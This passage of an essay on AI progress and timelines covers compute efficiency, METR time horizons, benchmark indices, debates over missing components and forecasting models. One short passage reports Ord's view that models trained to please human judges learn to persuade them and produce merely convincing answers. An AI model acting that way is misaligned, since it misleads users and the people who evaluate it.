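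The other large gain came from a change in how laboratories split their compute between more weights and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most of any increase go to weights, so that ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The change is known as the Chinchilla rebalancing, after their model. Its benefit also depends on scale, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated it at 3.7-fold for 2023.

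| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the others they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are of the logarithm of the gain, because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88%.

This history combines a step and a curve. The transformer was a discrete invention, which fits the missing-component model. But laboratories achieved the full 352-fold gain over several years, as their budgets grew, rather than all at once in 2017. The transformer therefore changed the slope of the efficiency curve more than its level, and a chart of efficiency would have risen smoothly even if nobody had invented anything after 2017.

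The budget test gives a similarly mixed result. An LSTM keeps improving with compute, so it doesn't fail outright as Watt's leaky cylinder did. By the team's fitted lines, though, an LSTM would need several thousand times as much compute to match a transformer trained on the 2023 budget, and more than 50,000 times as much to match one trained on a thousand times that budget. A rich buyer could have done without the transformer for a small model, but no buyer could have for the largest models.

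The study extrapolates all of this from experiments that used around 10¹⁷ operations to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²², more than a hundred thousand times as much. Varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gave total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and a less cautious way of varying it gave gains from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain each time. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned one might also have a steeper slope. The study left out improvements in training data, which may explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between its total and the 22,000-fold estimate, and it stopped at 2023.

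### Time horizons

Loss is a poor guide to how useful a model is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a more practical measure. METR times skilled people, mostly software engineers and specialists in machine learning or security, on a set of tasks. A model then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

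In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its older set had become unreliable above 16 hours.

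Progress on this measure has sped up at least once. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave a doubling time of about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 on the old set. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, shows that fast growth continued but did not accelerate further. These estimates differ partly because the tasks differ. Enlarging the set alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

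*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the present pace. A bias that grew with task length would be worse, because it could make the doubling time itself wrong. This could happen if, for example, METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks.

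Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If AI improved at a constant rate, its time horizon would therefore grow quickly from 3 minutes to 30, then take much longer to reach 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. So some of the apparent bursts in the early record may come from the measuring scale. The recent trend is more trustworthy in this respect because it lies well above 30 minutes.

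### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the record-setting models since September 2024 and finds a gain of 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had gained about 6 points a year.

Individual models score both above and below the line. GPT-4 set a record of 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in the data had beaten it by mid-August, when the line was at 164.5. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to the Epoch Brief of 11 November 2026. The line was at 168 on that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

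AI Impacts measured a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. By that measure, Fable 5.2's 6-point lead is about five months of progress, while the smallest of the ten large jumps on AI Impacts' list was more than a century. The lead may also be smaller than it looks, because scores on the index can change. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The November newsletter gave it 169. If the whole scale had risen by 3 points, half of Fable 5.2's lead would disappear.

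METR's judgements of two related models fit the same pattern. In June METR (2026) found results for Claude Mythos 5 consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. In its November summary METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Improvement comes in jumps, as it does in the markets that Sood and colleagues studied, and one would expect jumps worth a few months of progress from laboratories that launch a new model several times a year.

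### Were reasoning models a step?

The clearest candidate for a step since the transformer is the reasoning model. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Such a model writes out a long chain of intermediate work before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model tries many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

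The index jumped and then kept rising faster than before, so a step alone can't explain the record. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for the others, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate of similar size. Ho and Berg judged in 2025 that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, about as much as growth in compute and algorithms together had been supplying every year. After a single step, the index should have gone back to gaining 6 points a year, but for two years it gained more than twice that.

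That leaves two possibilities, a single curve that accelerated or a new curve that replaced the old one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares them by fitting eight types of curve to early data on four measures of capability, then testing how well each predicted the following months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Curves that accelerate smoothly did nearly as well on some measures, so the data do not settle the question.

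The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result fits the idea that the new training method sped up progress on the kinds of work it targeted and left other kinds on the old trend.

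The new-curve reading has a mechanism, since reasoning models opened up additional ways to use compute, through reinforcement learning and longer thinking when the model is used. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training compute, so laboratories could increase it much faster than their total compute. Going from 1% of the total to half would be a fifty-fold increase that can happen only once. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the total, and progress might slow. ryan_greenblatt noted in 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had produced somewhat faster growth but no very large jumps.

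No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, perhaps because something else was speeding up progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

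The public index gives it some support. Records on the ECI rose by about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, and by about 18 a year from then until June 2026. Part of that difference comes from the choice of dates, since the October 2025 record was two points below the trend line.

Under the budget test, reasoning models resemble the copper-based superconductors. By 2023, reinforcement learning was decades old and GPT-4 existed, so a wealthy laboratory had the ingredients but did not know that combining them would work so well. After that discovery, reasoning models improved rapidly and fairly steadily.

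### How a smooth curve makes an abrupt difference

A model can improve steadily by every internal measure and still go from useless to useful within a year. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e, the chance of success is (1 − e)^100.

| Mistakes per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
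|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 66% | 2% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% |

The rate of mistakes halves from each row to the next, so the improvement is steady. Someone who tried the long task at the first two stages would have concluded that the model couldn't do it, but three stages later it would usually succeed. The figures are only illustrative, since real models can correct some of their mistakes, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

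Researchers have argued over this pattern as "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which language models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined appeared under scores that gave no credit for partly correct answers. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size.

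Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a forecaster who measures the right quantity can often see a new ability coming, much as someone who plotted the range of aeroplanes could have foreseen the first Atlantic flight. But a customer who needs the correct total can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so a model can become useful to that customer suddenly even if nothing unusual happened inside it. Sudden usefulness is therefore weak evidence that somebody found a missing component.

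### What a missing component would look like in these data

An index that averages many tasks can hide a missing component, because gains on tasks that don't need the component can keep the average rising. A sign of a missing component would be a group of tasks on which scores stay near zero from one generation of models to the next while the average climbs. Those tasks would also have to show no progress when partial credit is given. Otherwise, the low scores might only reflect strict scoring, a possibility also raised in the dispute over emergence.

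Time horizons could also reveal a missing ability. If every task longer than, say, a week required an ability that models lack, success on short tasks would approach 100% while success on the long ones didn't improve. The horizon would then stall near one week, however much compute labs added. METR had seen no sign of the exponential trend slowing by May 2026, and its November results don't show one either. But the horizon would stall only once it reached tasks that require the missing ability, and 27 hours is still short compared with most research projects.

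The gap between benchmarks and real work offers another check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' own tasks, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stays at 33-fold, which is about five doublings, real work follows the same curve as the benchmarks with a delay of a year and a half at the present pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If it keeps widening, real work is on a slower curve or is held back by something the benchmarks don't test. The OpenAI comparison covers only June to October 2026, too short a period to decide between these possibilities.

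Estimates of algorithmic progress could hide a complete stall. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern transformers would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. The same series would show no gain when compared with an ordinary transformer. Researchers who had run out of new ideas could therefore keep reporting exponential progress for as long as their budgets grew, so forecasters should ask how much the latest models gain over last year's methods at the same compute.

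Most suspicion of a missing component falls on work that depends on judgement, because a program can't easily check it and reinforcement learning is therefore hard to apply. In one of METR's tests, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers graded them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that none of the designs was useful to the researchers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six models met the standard expected of Epoch AI's employees on real tasks from their jobs. Models had not yet crossed an important threshold in these tests, but progress wasn't flat, since METR's grades for evaluation design had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

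## The claim that AI still lacks an essential component

Most researchers who think AI lacks an essential component have said which one, and did so before the outcome was known. The objection from hindsight therefore doesn't apply to them, and anyone can check their claims against each new generation of models.

Many of their colleagues have shared this suspicion. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The wording leaves open what counts as a current approach. OpenAI had released the first reasoning models only six months earlier. If their training method counts as new, the 76% were arguably right that something had to be added,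 but if it counts as more scaling, they arguably underrated scaling. The best time horizon has since risen from about an hour to as much as 27 hours, which weakens the majority's case but doesn't refute it, because the respondents were judging a route to AGI, not to longer software tasks.

### Learning from experience

A language model's weights normally stop changing when its training ends, and whatever it picks up during a task lasts only as long as the text it is working with. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed see this as a central defect. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base their argument on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore hold only an approximation of the world and must keep updating that approximation.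 *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* extends the argument to agents of any size, on the grounds that an agent is itself part of the world it has to deal with.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on new material changes the same weights that stored the old material, so the network loses earlier skills as it gains new ones. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few of a network's least-used units so that it stays able to learn. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his proposed design, in which each weight has its own learned step size, the amount one new experience can change it. A weight that stores something reliable could then change slowly while another adapts fast.

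Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build such agents. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas", and on the podcast he estimated that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. They aim to build a network with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

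Epoch AI tested whether models learn from experience by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. Each model played the game's opening section up to 30 times, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of its games would count. A game takes an experienced person two to four hours and is scored by the number of objectives reached, out of 21. An expert had reached 20. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far lower and did not improve over the 30 games.

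The models made mistakes that practice should correct. Players lose cards from their deck as a penalty, and a day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and so got about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 a round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play lost 3.5 cards a round. The models also kept returning to similar decks, although the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Even with a strategy guide that was effectively an answer key, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

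Newer models have changed this result. To separate learning from general skill, Epoch AI began comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. In July the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting and other leading models gained two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, worked out how to use one card to avoid most of the game's difficulties. Earlier models had held the card without seeing its potential. Epoch AI banned it, though the best human player had relied on it too. Leading models now score above the median person on average.

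These models still don't change their weights. They improve by writing notes and reading them later, which supports the reply that memory tools may substitute for continual learning. But the notes are often poor. An outside audit in July found that they contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI also tried 18 games instead of 10 but dropped the longer runs in September because the extra games had little effect, whereas a person learning a job needs to keep improving after ten attempts.

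Memory of this kind could still improve gradually. When a model's working text grows too long, software condenses it into a summary. This step, called compaction, happens several times in a single game of Earthborne Rangers. Suppose each summary keeps 95% of the useful lessons. About 60% would survive ten compactions, but less than 1% would survive a hundred. If each summary kept 99.5%, about 61% would survive a hundred. Steadily better summaries could therefore extend a model's memory from less than a day to weeks without any new component.

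The budget test gives a mixed answer, because money can buy retention but perhaps not fast learning. A buyer with unlimited money could retrain a private copy of a model every night on all its old data plus the day's events. This would avoid catastrophic forgetting, because the model would keep training on the old data, but it would mean paying for a full training run each time. The model would probably still learn much less than a person from a single day's events, because neural networks usually need many examples. The gains on Epoch AI's test suggest that learning through notes is improving steadily, although they cover only three months, and the test's rules changed during that time.

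### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, whose 1989 digit network Karpathy rebuilt, is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop "world models". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his definition, in which a world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A machine with a world model can plan by trying actions inside it and carrying out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun says almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and he regards language models as essentially a dead end.

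Part of his case concerns data. He often estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second. The child has therefore received about 115 trillion bytes of visual data, comparable to all the text a large language model learns from. Text also leaves out much of what a child learns by looking, such as how a cup falls.

Predicting video is hard, however, because most of its detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is unpredictable. LeCun's answer, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* sketches, is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene instead of the pixels, so it can ignore such detail. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned this way from more than a million hours of video. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings,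 it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were not in its training data.

LeCun's main evidence is what machines still can't do. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* lists his examples: no car drives itself everywhere a person could, no robot does the housework, and no machine matches a ten-year-old or even a house cat. These gaps are real, but they don't show what causes them. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in parts of several cities, so the gap in driving may be one of range, as it was for early aeroplanes.

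A household robot that works in any home fails the budget test in 2026, because no amount of money would buy one. As with the robot that tears shirts, this could be because a discovery is missing or because steady improvement hasn't yet gone far enough. Many definitions of AGI concern cognitive work, such as law, programming or research, and a machine might do most of that without knowing how to load a dishwasher. LeCun's component could therefore be essential for robots but not for AGI in that narrower sense. He would probably disagree, because he thinks that planning of any kind needs a world model. He doesn't expect a quick answer, and said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path.

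### Adapting to unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, a co-founder of the non-profit ARC Prize, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a model's success on a problem is weak evidence of intelligence if it has practised many similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025*, a technical report from January 2026, concluded that the reasoning of the leading models was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that it worked where their training had supplied the relevant knowledge.

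In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the rules, guess the goal and plan. People can solve every game, but the best models that spring scored below 1%, and they seemed to fail because they didn't understand the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one game in which Opus 4.7 quickly saw that two objects moved as mirror images and passed the first level. On the second level it discovered that it could move the axis of the mirror, but then began inventing rules about punching holes.

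The scores below come from ARC Prize's announcements and from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with only its own notes | September | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning saved | September | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98% |
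| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% |

Chollet had expected the test to last about a year, but it lasted about six months. After Astra's result, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). A month later, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his older charge that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years because the industry had overindulged in language models.

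Memory accounted for much of the difference. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed it when it grew too long. With extended reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with this added memory but only 35.2% under the standard conditions. Keeping a record of earlier work therefore helped far more than extra thinking did. This is good evidence for the reply about memory tools, at least for tasks that last hours rather than months.

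Astra also needed relatively little experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public and finds that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. But Astra's most successful run cost almost $19,000 for a set of fewer than 135 games, or more than $139 a game, while a person who attempted and completed a game received about $18.

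Nobody outside OpenAI knows what produced the improvement, so it is hard to say whether somebody found a missing component. Under the budget test it looks as if somebody did, because in April no sum would have bought a model that played these games well, and in September $19,000 was enough. The gain was narrow. On a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor.

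Other evidence suggests that steady improvement can produce a jump in scores when it crosses a threshold. On ARC Prize's list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72% in late September, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3% nine days later. Because one company released them so close together, the two models probably share most of their methods. Size therefore seems to matter. ARC Prize also noticed that a leading model tends either to miss a game's mechanics or, once it understands them, to play about as efficiently as a person. A small gain in understanding could then produce a large gain in score, just as a slightly lower error rate makes a 100-step task feasible.

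The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs another component, symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly rather than as patterns of weights. In its notes on these games, Astra wrote down the positions of objects, the rules that governed them and its planned moves in a compact algebra of its own. In a separate test that let it run code, it also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. By LeCun's definition these are world models, though of small worlds with fixed rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the result vindicating, but he said the key question was how robust the ability is and complained that little is known about how the system works. If OpenAI did not build the ability in deliberately, it arose as a by-product of training, as multi-digit arithmetic had.

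ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world has neither. It is already designing a harder test. Leading models have now nearly saturated all three of its benchmarks, and this record can support opposite conclusions. Sceptics were wrong each time about how long a gap would last, but each time a gap closed, people found another. As Ord said in the July 2026 interview on AI timelines, there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten.

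### Skills that no program can check

Ord's own candidate for the missing component is a way to learn skills when no program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models depends on automatic checks, and most work can't be checked that way. In Ord's example, an AI that learned to run a profitable café by this kind of trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He adds that there is little theory about how a system could surpass human level at such skills.

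Where no program can check a model's work, companies can pay people to judge it, but a model trained to please judges may learn to persuade them. Ord thinks this has already happened to some extent, and that today's models produce answers their users will find convincing. Marcus likewise expects the newest models to do best where programs can verify the results.

The café is a good example for the budget test. If 100,000 cafés failed and each lost $300,000, the losses would total $30 billion, which a large government could pay for one skill but not for hundreds. Time is a bigger problem. It takes perhaps a year to find out whether a café is profitable, so an AI that learned over 100 successive rounds of 1,000 cafés would need a century. As with the army and its calculators, more money allows more trials at once but doesn't make each one finish sooner.

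Training in simulated cafés would be faster, but Sutton and Javed think that training on synthetic data is a big mistake, since any simulator is far simpler than the world. If they are right, an AI would have to learn from a few real cafés, as people do, and the ability Ord thinks is missing would be much the same as the component they think is missing. But the gap could also close gradually, as METR's rising grades for evaluation design suggest.

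### Hill-climbing and rare ideas

Ord's further argument concerns how researchers would find whatever is missing. AI companies expect their models to speed up AI research. Much of that research resembles hill-climbing, in which researchers make a small change to the current design, keep it if a score improves, and repeat. AI can already do much of this. But Ord thinks that research may also need rare conceptual ideas, such as connectionism (the proposal that networks of simple units could produce intelligence) or the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. In July he said that AI had not shown it could produce such ideas.

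He made the same distinction in mathematics. Someone has to choose a question worth asking before anyone proves a statement, and he ranks inventing a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, above both. Calculators took over work that had filled about half of mathematicians' time, and software later took over most of their algebra, but neither ended the profession.

Within five months AI had settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics and computer science. In September about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, and on which many other results depended. In November OpenAI proved that,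 in a standard model of computation, the fastest possible Fourier transform of n numbers takes about n√(log n) operations. The familiar method takes about n log n, which is roughly four times as many for a million numbers, ignoring constants. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample by its model Claude that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem.

All of these results answer questions that people had already posed, and computer proof checkers could confirm them, so they are the kind of work Ord expected AI to do well. None of them started a new field or showed mathematicians which questions to ask next. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists made a similar distinction in September, when they wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

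But "hill-climbing" is a poor description of this work. Most experts had believed that 3-SAT needed exponential time, and small adjustments to the known methods had never got past that barrier. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm for the company's refutation with no human input, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's argument in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. A defender of Sutton could answer that the proof checker evaluated the outputs, and that his objection still holds wherever no checker exists. The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence of originality, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, though OpenAI denies this.

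Some ideas fall between Ord's two kinds because they are surprising answers to clear questions. Many of the advances that ended the dormancy of neural networks were of this kind. Backpropagation, ReLUs and the transformer each solved a problem that somebody could state in advance, and a program could score the result. If AI's missing component is another idea like these, such as a training rule that adds new skills without erasing old ones, the autumn's results suggest that AI could help find it.

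A missing idea like connectionism would be different, because it would change what people try to measure, and no score would reward it in advance. There is no example of AI producing such an idea in the autumn. This is only weak evidence that it can't, because such ideas take a long time to recognise. Most AI researchers didn't accept neural networks until more than half a century after the perceptron.

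The Navier–Stokes search also makes the budget test harder to apply. The test's rule that the buyer can't purchase discoveries made sense when nobody could buy one reliably. But a company can now pay to run ten thousand agents for 88 hours, which is about a century of machine time. Where a program can check the answer, that spending buys a fair chance of a discovery, so the hazard rate for a missing component of that kind will rise with spending on compute.

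## AI timeline forecasts built on each model

Forecasters who think AI lacks nothing essential have to guess how far away the threshold is, while those who think a component is missing have to guess how often such components are found. Most published timelines rest mainly on one of these guesses, though readers can rarely tell which from the headline date.

### Computing power as the threshold

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a forecast based on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody could measure that, so she based her estimates on biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and the highest was all the computation that nervous systems did over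 the course of evolution. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for training a network about the size of a brain the way engineers train networks.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 10³³ | 30% |
| Information in the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
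| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | – | 10% |

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double about every two years. Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows about 2.5-fold a year. Her median date was around 2050.

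The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. At 2.5-fold growth a year, it takes about 43 years to get from the lowest to the highest, so uncertainty about the threshold accounts for most of the spread in her dates. Inputs have since grown much faster. At recent rates of progress in training compute and algorithms, effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year and would cover the same range in 16 years. The gap between the anchors for short and long tasks would shrink from 15 years to under six. Faster growth therefore narrows the forecast as well as bringing the median closer, even if nobody learns more about where the threshold is.

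The lowest anchor has already failed. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about twenty times a human lifetime's worth, and it did not transform the world. That anchor had only 5% of the weight, so this changes the forecast little. A bigger weakness is that the method treats a missing component as a need for more computation. Cotra allowed for a requirement beyond all the anchors only through the 10% she gave to "none of these". In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

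### Replacing programmers, then researchers

The best-known threshold forecasts today come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group expressed this threshold as a time horizon and extrapolated METR's trend to estimate when AI would reach it.

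Nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because of data, which led him to think that horizons doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. It was also partly a judgement: Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower the threshold from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at an 80% success rate. Lowering the threshold removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace.

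If the threshold could lie anywhere between one working month and a hundred working years, the range covers about ten doublings. That is six years of uncertainty at the older doubling time of 210 days, and three years at the present one of 3.6 months.

By August the group preferred to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

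The threshold matters less on this measure. Using 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months. Present-day uplift is harder to estimate. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 but thought this too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2029 if uplift starts at 1.2 and in autumn 2027 if it starts at 4.

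The three forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

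An uplift that doubles every five months can't produce a date of 2070, even with a lot of noise. Lifland's late tail presumably allows for growth that stalls or a component that nobody finds, so his forecast follows the curve model for early dates and the missing-component model for late ones.

Progress has so far been somewhat slower than the group's scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July the figure was closer to 75%.

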